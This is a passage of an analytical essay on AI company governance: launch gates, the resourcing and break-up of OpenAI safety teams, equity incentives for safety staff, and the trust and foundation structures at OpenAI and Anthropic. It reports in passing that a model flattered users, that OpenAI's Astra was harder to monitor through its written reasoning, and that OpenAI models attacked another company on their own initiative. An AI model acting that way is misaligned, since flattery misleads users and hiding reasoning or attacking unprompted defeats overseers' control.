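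Anthropic did restrict a release that year without the old commitment. It first distributed Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, to about 40 large corporations, according to Parameter. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The restrictions presumably cost Anthropic some sales, so they are evidence that its executives will sometimes give up revenue voluntarily. But the same executives could lift a voluntary restriction if it became too expensive.

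### Which risks stop a launch

These cases suggest that launch gates may work for risks that are measurable, catastrophic or likely to cause legal trouble, but fail for diffuse harms from behavior that makes a product more popular. The GPT-4o and Astra decisions fit this explanation well. Astra's hacking ability was clear in tests, and OpenAI had set a threshold for it years earlier. HH's flattery kept people coming back, and the only objection before launch was that it felt wrong.

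Harms that affect a small share of users are hard to detect. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 out of 800 million people. If a new version raised that share to 0.10%, another 240,000 people would show such signs. By the formula used earlier for auditing ads, an A/B test would need about 148,000 people on each version to detect the increase reliably, and OpenAI would have to be checking for those signs. In the spring of 2025, it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

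A rise in use is also poor evidence that a chatbot is good for its users. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but even then their heavy use would be weak evidence that it helps them.

One problem with this explanation is that whether a harm is measurable depends partly on whether a company pays to measure it. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI launched HH without one. A gate that covers only measurable harms therefore gives a company a reason not to build certain tests.

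Popularity doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases either, because OpenAI also wanted to sell Astra's hacking ability. A more important difference may be that OpenAI could restrict that ability to selected customers and sell the rest of the model to everyone else. It had no equally easy way to sell HH without its personality.

The severity of a risk isn't enough to ensure that a company will delay a release, as Anthropic showed when it gave up a commitment to pause over catastrophic risks. The expected length of the delay may matter more. OpenAI knew roughly what it had to fix before releasing Astra, and fixed it within weeks. No company has yet shown publicly that it would hold back a release if the fix took a year.

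OpenAI may also have become more careful because it had recently been embarrassed. It launched HH before the public complaints and slowed Astra after the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of embarrassment is hard to separate from that of legal risk. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and it had made its chatbot safer for vulnerable users as such claims accumulated.

There are too few cases to choose between these explanations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. Astra's danger was measurable, potentially catastrophic and legally sensitive, so we can't tell from this case which of these mattered. A more informative case would be a popular model that fails a good sycophancy test a week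 before launch, with no lawsuit or recent scandal to make the decision easier.

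## Protected staff, computing power and pay for AI safety teams

Before a sycophancy test can stop a launch, researchers have to design it, run it on enough conversations and be willing to report a bad result. A company that controls those researchers' jobs, computing power and pay can weaken the evidence used in launch decisions without changing the rules for making them.

Suppose a safety team has full authority to block a release, and a new model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 1,000. If the team tests n conversations, its chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

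1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model has a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, a safety team that tests 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company cuts the team's computing power by 90%, the team can test only 300, and the chance falls to 26%. When it misses the fault, the team truthfully reports that it found nothing, and the company releases the model with the team's approval. Losing staff or time has a similar effect. In 2024, OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024).

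### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety teams have the best-documented history. Two of the four teams below dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

| Team | Purpose | Known resources | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, from July 2023 | Finding ways to control AI smarter than people | About 25 staff at the end, and a promise of 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned |
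| AGI Readiness | Advising OpenAI on how ready the world was for more advanced AI | Included a group of economic researchers | OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, as its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment, from September 2024 | Promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity | Seven staff | OpenAI broke it up by February 2026 |
| Preparedness, from 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designing safeguards | A head's post advertised at $550,000 a year | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in late July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

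OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The wording was vague, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it in full while the team's share of the company's total capacity shrank to almost nothing. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, that it handed over a fifth of them in equal parts over four years, and that its total capacity tripled every year (an invented rate). The team would receive 5 units a year, which is 5% of the company's capacity in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third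 and 0.2% in the fourth.

Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. According to Fortune, Murati also often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, so at least one of the people allocating computing power had commercial demands to satisfy.

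These accounts come from half a dozen anonymous people, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team lasted only ten months, so if OpenAI had meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise. The refused requests are therefore better evidence of the team's dependence than its failure to receive the promised 20%.

Interconnects blamed the company's need for capital, but internal politics probably mattered too. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman and never resumed work after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after that, while another said they had existed from the start. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to secure its computing power. A written budget for several years would have made the team less dependent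 on his influence.

A manager could also refuse such requests without being hostile to safety research. In Big Technology's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI would not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. When a company can't fully supply its main products, giving computing time to long-term safety research immediately and obviously leaves less for those products, while the benefit may be years away.

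After the resignations, OpenAI folded Superalignment into its broader research efforts (Goldman, 2024). The team had never had the power to block a release, so OpenAI lost research on whether its methods would work for stronger models, along with many of the people who could do such research. By August, about half of its safety-focused staff had left over a few months, including John Schulman, a cofounder (Fortune, 2024).

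The next two team break-ups are weaker evidence of revenue pressure. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced that it was disbanding and that he was resigning. OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist and other members elsewhere, according to Quartz. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He wanted to work more independently and left on good terms. However, a colleague who left soon afterwards no longer saw a place at OpenAI for the same kind of research.

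Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and the rest of its staff moved to other teams. Achiam had left the company by August. Neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment seems to have made a decision that cost OpenAI revenue, so OpenAI may have disbanded them for reasons other than revenue.

Fast-growing companies also reorganize their product teams often, so a fair test would compare how long safety teams and product teams last at the same company. Whatever the reasons they ended, Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half, which is too short for much long-term research.

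### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

Preparedness was more directly connected to OpenAI's launch decisions. It studied whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, manipulate people, escape control or improve themselves, according to PCW Plus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*.

Leadership of OpenAI's preparedness team was unstable. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and gave up the job within a year to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI later advertised the job at a salary of $550,000, according to Fortune. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about six months, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026).

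In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI would replace his role with an executive in charge of both areas. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro would study the effects of self-improving AI.

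An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report on August 18, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by that date. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

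The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The newspaper did not claim that the work had stopped, and OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether specialists who share a boss still make up a team, and neither account gives the details needed to settle that.

The specialist in biological risks might get a worrying result and need three more engineers and a month of computing time. If Jain can provide both and also writes the specialist's appraisal, OpenAI is essentially right and has mainly changed a layer of management. If the specialist has to ask the head of a research group that is trying to finish a model, the newspaper's description is more accurate. Jain's own boss also matters, because an executive responsible for both research and safety has to choose between them whenever resources are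 short.

OpenAI's motive is also uncertain. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the change came just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, while the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion. OpenAI may have wanted to show investors a simpler organization, but it also had good reason to change safety arrangements that had just failed. Senior business executives left during the same months, so the departures may have had causes besides a dispute over safety.

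About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra. The new arrangement did not prevent that decision, whoever prompted it. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI dissolved the team, as Facebook did with its civic integrity team, and the firewall still weakened. OpenAI's account is that the team survived in a different form, in which case its independence depends on how much Jain controls.

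### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Other companies have made similar changes. Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team in early 2023, while it was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles, and Microsoft kept the office that writes them. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

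A company can change a team's character without dissolving it. Google kept its ethical AI team but lost both of the team's leaders within three months, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Interconnects compares OpenAI's departures to these "high-profile firings", though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which defended the end of Superalignment in 2024, raises the question of why several leading labs have made similar moves. The labs may have learned that separate safety teams work badly. But they could also all be making the same mistake under the same competitive pressure, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for either view.

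### Separate or embedded teams

Brockman said OpenAI's 2026 reorganization would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. After Leike resigned, he and Altman had similarly called for "a very tight feedback loop" and put more emphasis on testing models already in development.

There are good reasons to support their argument. A model's behavior comes largely from its training, and a safety researcher who works beside the training engineers can question a reward before it does damage. An embedded researcher might have objected when someone first proposed the thumbs-up reward that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, whereas a separate team would probably have seen only the finished model. Embedded researchers also don't have to wait for access, and engineers may be more willing to listen to a colleague than to an inspector. Interconnects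 adds that making ChatGPT safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional supports embedding with the examples of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Managers ignored safety teams' warnings about Challenger's faulty seals and Columbia's loose insulating foam. The newsletter concludes that every part of an AI company should be responsible for safety. One reader replied that the disasters show the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that having none is safer. The reply is a good one, since managers can also ignore an embedded engineer, and fewer people will hear about it.

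Another reader pointed out that Superalignment was a research project, not an internal watchdog. On that view, a company can make all its engineers responsible for safety and still pay a separate group to study problems that no product team has time for.

The author also gave little weight to Leike's complaints because Leike had just lost an internal power struggle. The author asked for even one example of a model behaving as worried researchers had predicted. That was a reasonable challenge at the time, but OpenAI's models have since attacked another company on their own initiative, which comes close to such an example. Five of Kahn's sources also support Leike's claim that his team was "struggling for compute."

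One advantage of a separate team, which is hard to reproduce by embedding, is that it can see risks that cut across subjects. Astra, for example, was much better at hacking than earlier models and also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A cybersecurity specialist might notice the first change and a monitoring specialist the second, but the greater danger is a model that is both good at hacking and harder to monitor. OpenAI reported both findings, so someone was considering them together. Its Safety Advisory Group could do this regularly, though it depends on the results that specialists bring to it.

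The other advantage of a separate team is the freedom to object. Suppose a product team has already missed two deadlines when its embedded safety researcher finds a problem. Reporting it will delay the people she works with every day and may annoy the manager who writes her appraisal. In a separate team, her manager would expect her to find such problems.

But formal separation did not protect Superalignment. Its members could object freely, yet they lacked the computing power for their more ambitious research. Leike described the experience as "sailing against the wind". A company can also embed researchers with the training engineers and include them in meetings while someone outside the product team decides their pay, appraisals and computing budget.

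### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, are a more ambiguous case. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into readable text was working better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defense.

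The scientific reasons are plausible, and researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years have their own reasons to want results soon. A suspicious observer could still see the announcement as a concession to impatient investors, because it came two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. But the new horizon is much longer than the six months that Brockman asked OpenAI's staff to plan around.

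The team can work closer to products without becoming less independent. A monitor can cost Anthropic money if it reveals bad behavior in a popular model, but customers also want to know when an AI agent has gone wrong, so the business side has a reason to pay for monitors. It has much less reason to pay for research into whether a model has dangerous tendencies that the monitors miss. If the team stops trying to explain networks more fully, any such tendencies may take longer to discover.

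So far this is a change of priorities, with no public sign that anyone overruled the researchers. It would look more like erosion if the business side had asked for the 18-month limit, or if Anthropic kept funding monitors but dropped the research needed to check them.

### A researcher with $4 million in shares

Even a well-funded safety researcher with a sympathetic manager may lose money by recommending a delay. Suppose she owns $4 million of her company's shares and believes that a delay would cut their price by 5%. She stands to lose

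$4,000,000 × 0.05 = $200,000

She doesn't have to be greedy for this to matter. It may simply become easier to believe that an ambiguous test result is harmless.

A 5% fall in the share price is probably too large for an ordinary delay. At a company worth $1 trillion, it would erase $50 billion, more than 300 times the $150 million in the earlier illustration of a four-week delay to Astra. Investors would react that strongly only if they thought the delay signalled a deeper problem. If the price fell by 0.5% instead, she would lose $20,000. But her judgement depends on the loss she expects, and she may well overestimate it.

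Shares also give her some reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt the company too. Let p be the probability that releasing the model now leads to a disaster that halves the share price, and assume that the delay would prevent it. Her shares give her a reason to prefer the delay when

p × 0.50 > 0.05

or when p is above 10%. If she thinks the probability is 3%, her financial interest is in releasing the model, although most people would consider a 3% chance of disaster far too high. The most her shares can lose is their whole value, however many other people the disaster harms.

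The simplest remedy is to pay safety staff a fixed cash salary. This would be stricter than the rules for bank analysts, which let their pay depend on the whole firm's results. It would also be expensive. AI companies attract people with shares that might multiply in value, and a good researcher who can't have them may join a product team or a rival unless the company offers enough extra cash to make up for it. She would also still own any shares she already had, and her colleagues would still lose money if she recommended a delay.

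She could diversify the shares she already owns. If she sells $3.6 million of them and buys a broad investment fund, a 5% fall in the company's share price costs her $20,000 instead of $200,000. But she may know about a bad test result before investors do, and selling because of it could be insider trading. US rules allow insiders to sell on a schedule they set before learning such information, so the company could help her set one up when she joins. If the company isn't publicly listed, she may have to wait for it to arrange a sale.

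Delayed vesting, under which employees receive their shares over several years, has more mixed effects. It gives the researcher a stake in harms that appear slowly, such as lawsuits over a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. But it also makes being fired very expensive. With $3 million of her $4 million still unvested, she would lose that $3 million if her objection got her fired, 15 times what she would lose from the fall in the share price. She may therefore worry much more about offending her manager than about the share price.

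Until 2024, OpenAI's terms put even vested shares at risk. According to Kahn, departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it publicly, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Those who refused would lose their shares too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that it was changing the paperwork. Even so, the fear of losing their shares led some of Kahn's sources to insist on anonymity.

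A company could reduce this fear by letting a safety researcher's shares keep vesting for two years after a dismissal, except in cases of serious misconduct. It would sometimes pay people it had fired for good reasons. Someone would also have to decide what counts as misconduct, and the rule would do little to protect a researcher if the executive whose release she had delayed made that decision.

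## Trusts, foundations and boards above the business

An executive who wants a release can often transfer, underfund or dismiss the people who object to it, so those people need someone who can overrule the executive. At an ordinary company that is the board of directors. But shareholders elect the board, and most shareholders bought their shares to make money. Some news organizations and AI companies have therefore given some control to a trust, foundation or committee run by people who are not supposed to care about profit.

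A trust, foundation or board that can appoint and remove a company's directors can indirectly choose its chief executive. If it can dismiss executives itself, it doesn't need to persuade the directors to do so. With a veto over a sale, it can stop the owners from selling the company to someone who never agreed to the arrangement. All of these powers depend on trustees learning of decisions before they are made, because afterwards they can only object. A body with its own money can also turn down a profitable offer without asking the business to cover the loss.

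### Three ways to protect a newsroom

The Scott Trust has nearly all of these powers. In 1936 John Scott, whose family owned the Manchester Guardian, gave his shares to a trust to keep the paper independent and to avoid inheritance taxes that might have forced a sale. The trust, which became a limited company in 2008, owns the whole business and appoints the Guardian's editor. Its main instruction to a new editor is to carry on "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore".

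The trust faced a serious test in 1966, when the Guardian was losing money and Laurence Scott, who ran the business, sought a merger with The Times. The editor, Alastair Hetherington, fought the plan with the support of the trust's chairman, Richard Scott, and the merger did not happen. The trust could afford to keep the paper separate partly because the group also owned the profitable Manchester Evening News. Later the profits came from Auto Trader, a car-sales business. The group sold its remaining stake in 2014 for about £600 million and invested the money. The endowment is now roughly £1.3 billion, so withdrawing 3% a year would cover annual losses of about £39 million.

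Trustees who are independent from profit can still side against journalists. In December 2024 the Scott Trust approved the sale of the Guardian's sister paper, the Observer, to the startup Tortoise Media, although journalists at both papers went on strike against it.

Reuters chose a narrower protection when it sold shares to the public in 1984. It issued a single Founders Share to a company run by independent trustees, who could outvote all other shareholders if a buyer tried to take control. The trustees were to uphold principles dating from 1941, including that Reuters should never fall into the hands of one "interest, group or faction". In 2008 they waived their veto and let the Canadian company Thomson buy Reuters, which gave the Thomson family a majority of the combined company. This was the only time a single owner took control. The family promised to support the principles, and Reuters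 arguably needed a stronger partner to compete with Bloomberg. The trustees can still veto other buyers.

When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the buyer agreed to pay at least $325 million a year for Reuters news for 30 years. That guaranteed income makes sudden cuts to the newsroom harder to justify, though it doesn't make the newsroom independent of its owner.

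The Dow Jones special committee was the weakest of the three. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, in 2007. To reassure the selling family, News Corp agreed to a five-member committee whose approval it would need to appoint or dismiss the Journal's top editors. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the new owners. The committee found out after he had agreed to go. It complained publicly that News Corp should have told it earlier but did not try to reverse his departure, and a month later it approved Robert Thomson, a Murdoch executive, as his successor.

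News Corp had found an easy way around the rule, which required the committee to approve a dismissal but not a resignation under a settlement. A better rule would have covered negotiated departures too and required the company to notify the committee before talks began. The committee also had little to bargain with, because it had no shares, no say over the budget and no directors of its own.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

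In 2023 OpenAI's board looked much stronger than that committee. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

On November 17, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, threatened to join Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the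 board.

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, as well as loyalty to him. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal. The employees' letter therefore can't show which motive mattered more.

It is not clear, though, that investors overturned a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board was poorly informed long before the fight over his dismissal.

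The directors also weakened their own position by failing to explain themselves to the staff, win over Microsoft or have a lasting replacement ready. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, but the case shows that a legal right to dismiss a popular chief executive is not enough if the staff can leave together and a rich partner is ready to hire them.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, which would have made it easier to raise capital. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have gone to court. Under the restructuring of October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the business, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft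 held about 27%. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general added several conditions before agreeing not to oppose the deal:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
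- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

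The first condition is unusually strict, since an ordinary public benefit corporation may balance safety against profit. Somebody still has to decide which questions are about safety. A dispute over a model that helps build weapons would obviously qualify, but OpenAI's managers could have treated the flattering GPT-4o update as a question of tone and weighed it like any other product decision.

The two boards also overlapped almost completely. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two such directors. Altman sat on both boards. A foundation can hardly supervise a board made up of its own directors, because they would have to overrule their own decisions.

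The foundation's wealth also gives it a conflict of interest. Like a safety researcher who owns shares, it loses money if a delay lowers the share price, and a 5% fall would cost it $6.5 billion. Even unselfish directors could mind that loss, because the foundation has promised $25 billion for work that includes curing diseases. A director could sincerely believe that $6.5 billion of medical research would do more good than another month of testing. The Scott Trust has less of this conflict because most of its money is invested outside the Guardian.

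Public investors may want further changes. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust before it had any public shareholders. It was already a public benefit corporation, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the main innovation was to give a trust a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board.

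The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are independent-minded and have reputations to protect, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees will probably need outside experts to challenge the company's account of a model's risks.

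Before the share sale, the trust could appoint four of the board's seven directors. One of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, weeks after the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. By October 7 the trust had not replaced Kreps, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The company's charter generally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so by leaving the seat empty the trust had given the deciding vote to the executive it was supposed to oversee.

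Anthropic then rearranged its shares for the stock market listing. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed for investors, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, also the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
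| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |

The trust's directors still make up a nominal majority of the board, but the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

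If the three directors chosen by the trust want to replace the chief executive over a dangerous release and the three chosen by shareholders do not, the seventh director decides. The founders could have rejected this person's appointment, and the trust cannot remove the director on its own for voting against the trust's directors. The trust therefore has much less power in a conflict with the founders than its nominal majority suggests. It would have more power in a conflict with outside investors, whom the founders might also oppose.

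The trustees also cannot intervene directly. Anthropic states in the filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They must work through the directors and by giving advice, which Anthropic has described as advice to its leaders on critical decisions, particularly about AI's risks. The pre-listing charter also entitled them to advance notice of some events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. An earlier version gave them only five calendar days to react to such a transfer of control, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. That is very little time to assess a buyer's safety record, though it might be enough to call a board meeting.

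### Who can change the trust

The charter seems to protect the trust well. In the version loops examined, the special share could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. But stockholders might be able to change the trust instead of the charter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes a provision under which a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Lawyers who described the arrangement in 2023 called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders.

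The failsafe is a reasonable precaution if the threshold is high, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else could remove them if they became incompetent. But a low threshold would let investors abolish the trust as soon as it cost them money. As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't check the threshold. It also had not published a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could choose.

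The share sale appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. In June, Fortune said a supermajority of investors held that power. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving it to the founders and employees together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees would receive shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

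Employees may be better guardians than investors, because many joined Anthropic for its mission and they know more about its models. But many also have a financial interest. Their special voting shares pay nothing, while their ordinary shares would fall in value if the trust blocked an important product. OpenAI's staff had similarly mixed motives when they demanded Altman's return.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the controlling vote is cast. If most of them can't agree, the vote follows the split among Class A votes, which lets the other shareholders decide. The special vote ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic. The trust may therefore matter most many years from now, whereas Anthropic's leaders expect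 the most dangerous decisions about AI much sooner.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's filing is unusually frank that its shareholders may lose money for the sake of the mission. It warns of decisions that may conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). It also warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect any shareholder vote. These warnings will make it harder for an investor who sues over a costly delay to claim surprise.

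As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not rank these, so the directors have wide discretion to decide that a profitable release is also the responsible one.

The legal form matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Ortutay, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also weigh the harm to the public.

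Anthropic says it gives up revenue, and cites its decision not to build image and video generators, which it calls "commercially attractive", so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. That probably cost it some sales, but staying out of a crowded market can also be good business. The founders could have made this choice and limited Mythos without the trust, so neither decision shows that the trust can stop a release the founders want. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

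The founders have tried to reduce their financial interest by pledging 80% of their shares to charity. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If they keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion in shares, a thousand times as much as the safety researcher in the earlier example. Someone that rich may, however, care less about losing a small part of their wealth. The filing also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

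### Capital, staff and legal power

Skeptics regard all such structures as temporary. They argue that only investors and giant cloud companies can pay for the computing power advanced AI needs, and that they will pay only if they expect a profit. If a trust or foundation refuses too much revenue, the money, computers and researchers can move to a rival, leaving the trustees in control of a company with few resources.

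The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, since Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without a board seat. Anthropic's filings also support it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google and Amazon hold mainly nonvoting shares, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, but the ability to withhold $30 billion gives Google leverage even without a vote.

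Investors are not always so demanding, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors nonetheless bought a record amount of stock with almost no influence attached. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This suggests that investors will give up control to own part of a company they want badly enough. It doesn't show that unequal votes cause success, because the companies that can insist on them are probably the most promising ones.

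However, they may do so because they trust the founders to make money, and limiting investors' power doesn't protect a safety team from the founders. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and its anti-fraud staff still worked under a revenue guardrail. Shareholder activists had pressed Meta for years to address children's safety, according to the Reuters report, and Meta resisted them. Weakening shareholders can therefore reduce pressure for safety as well as for profit.

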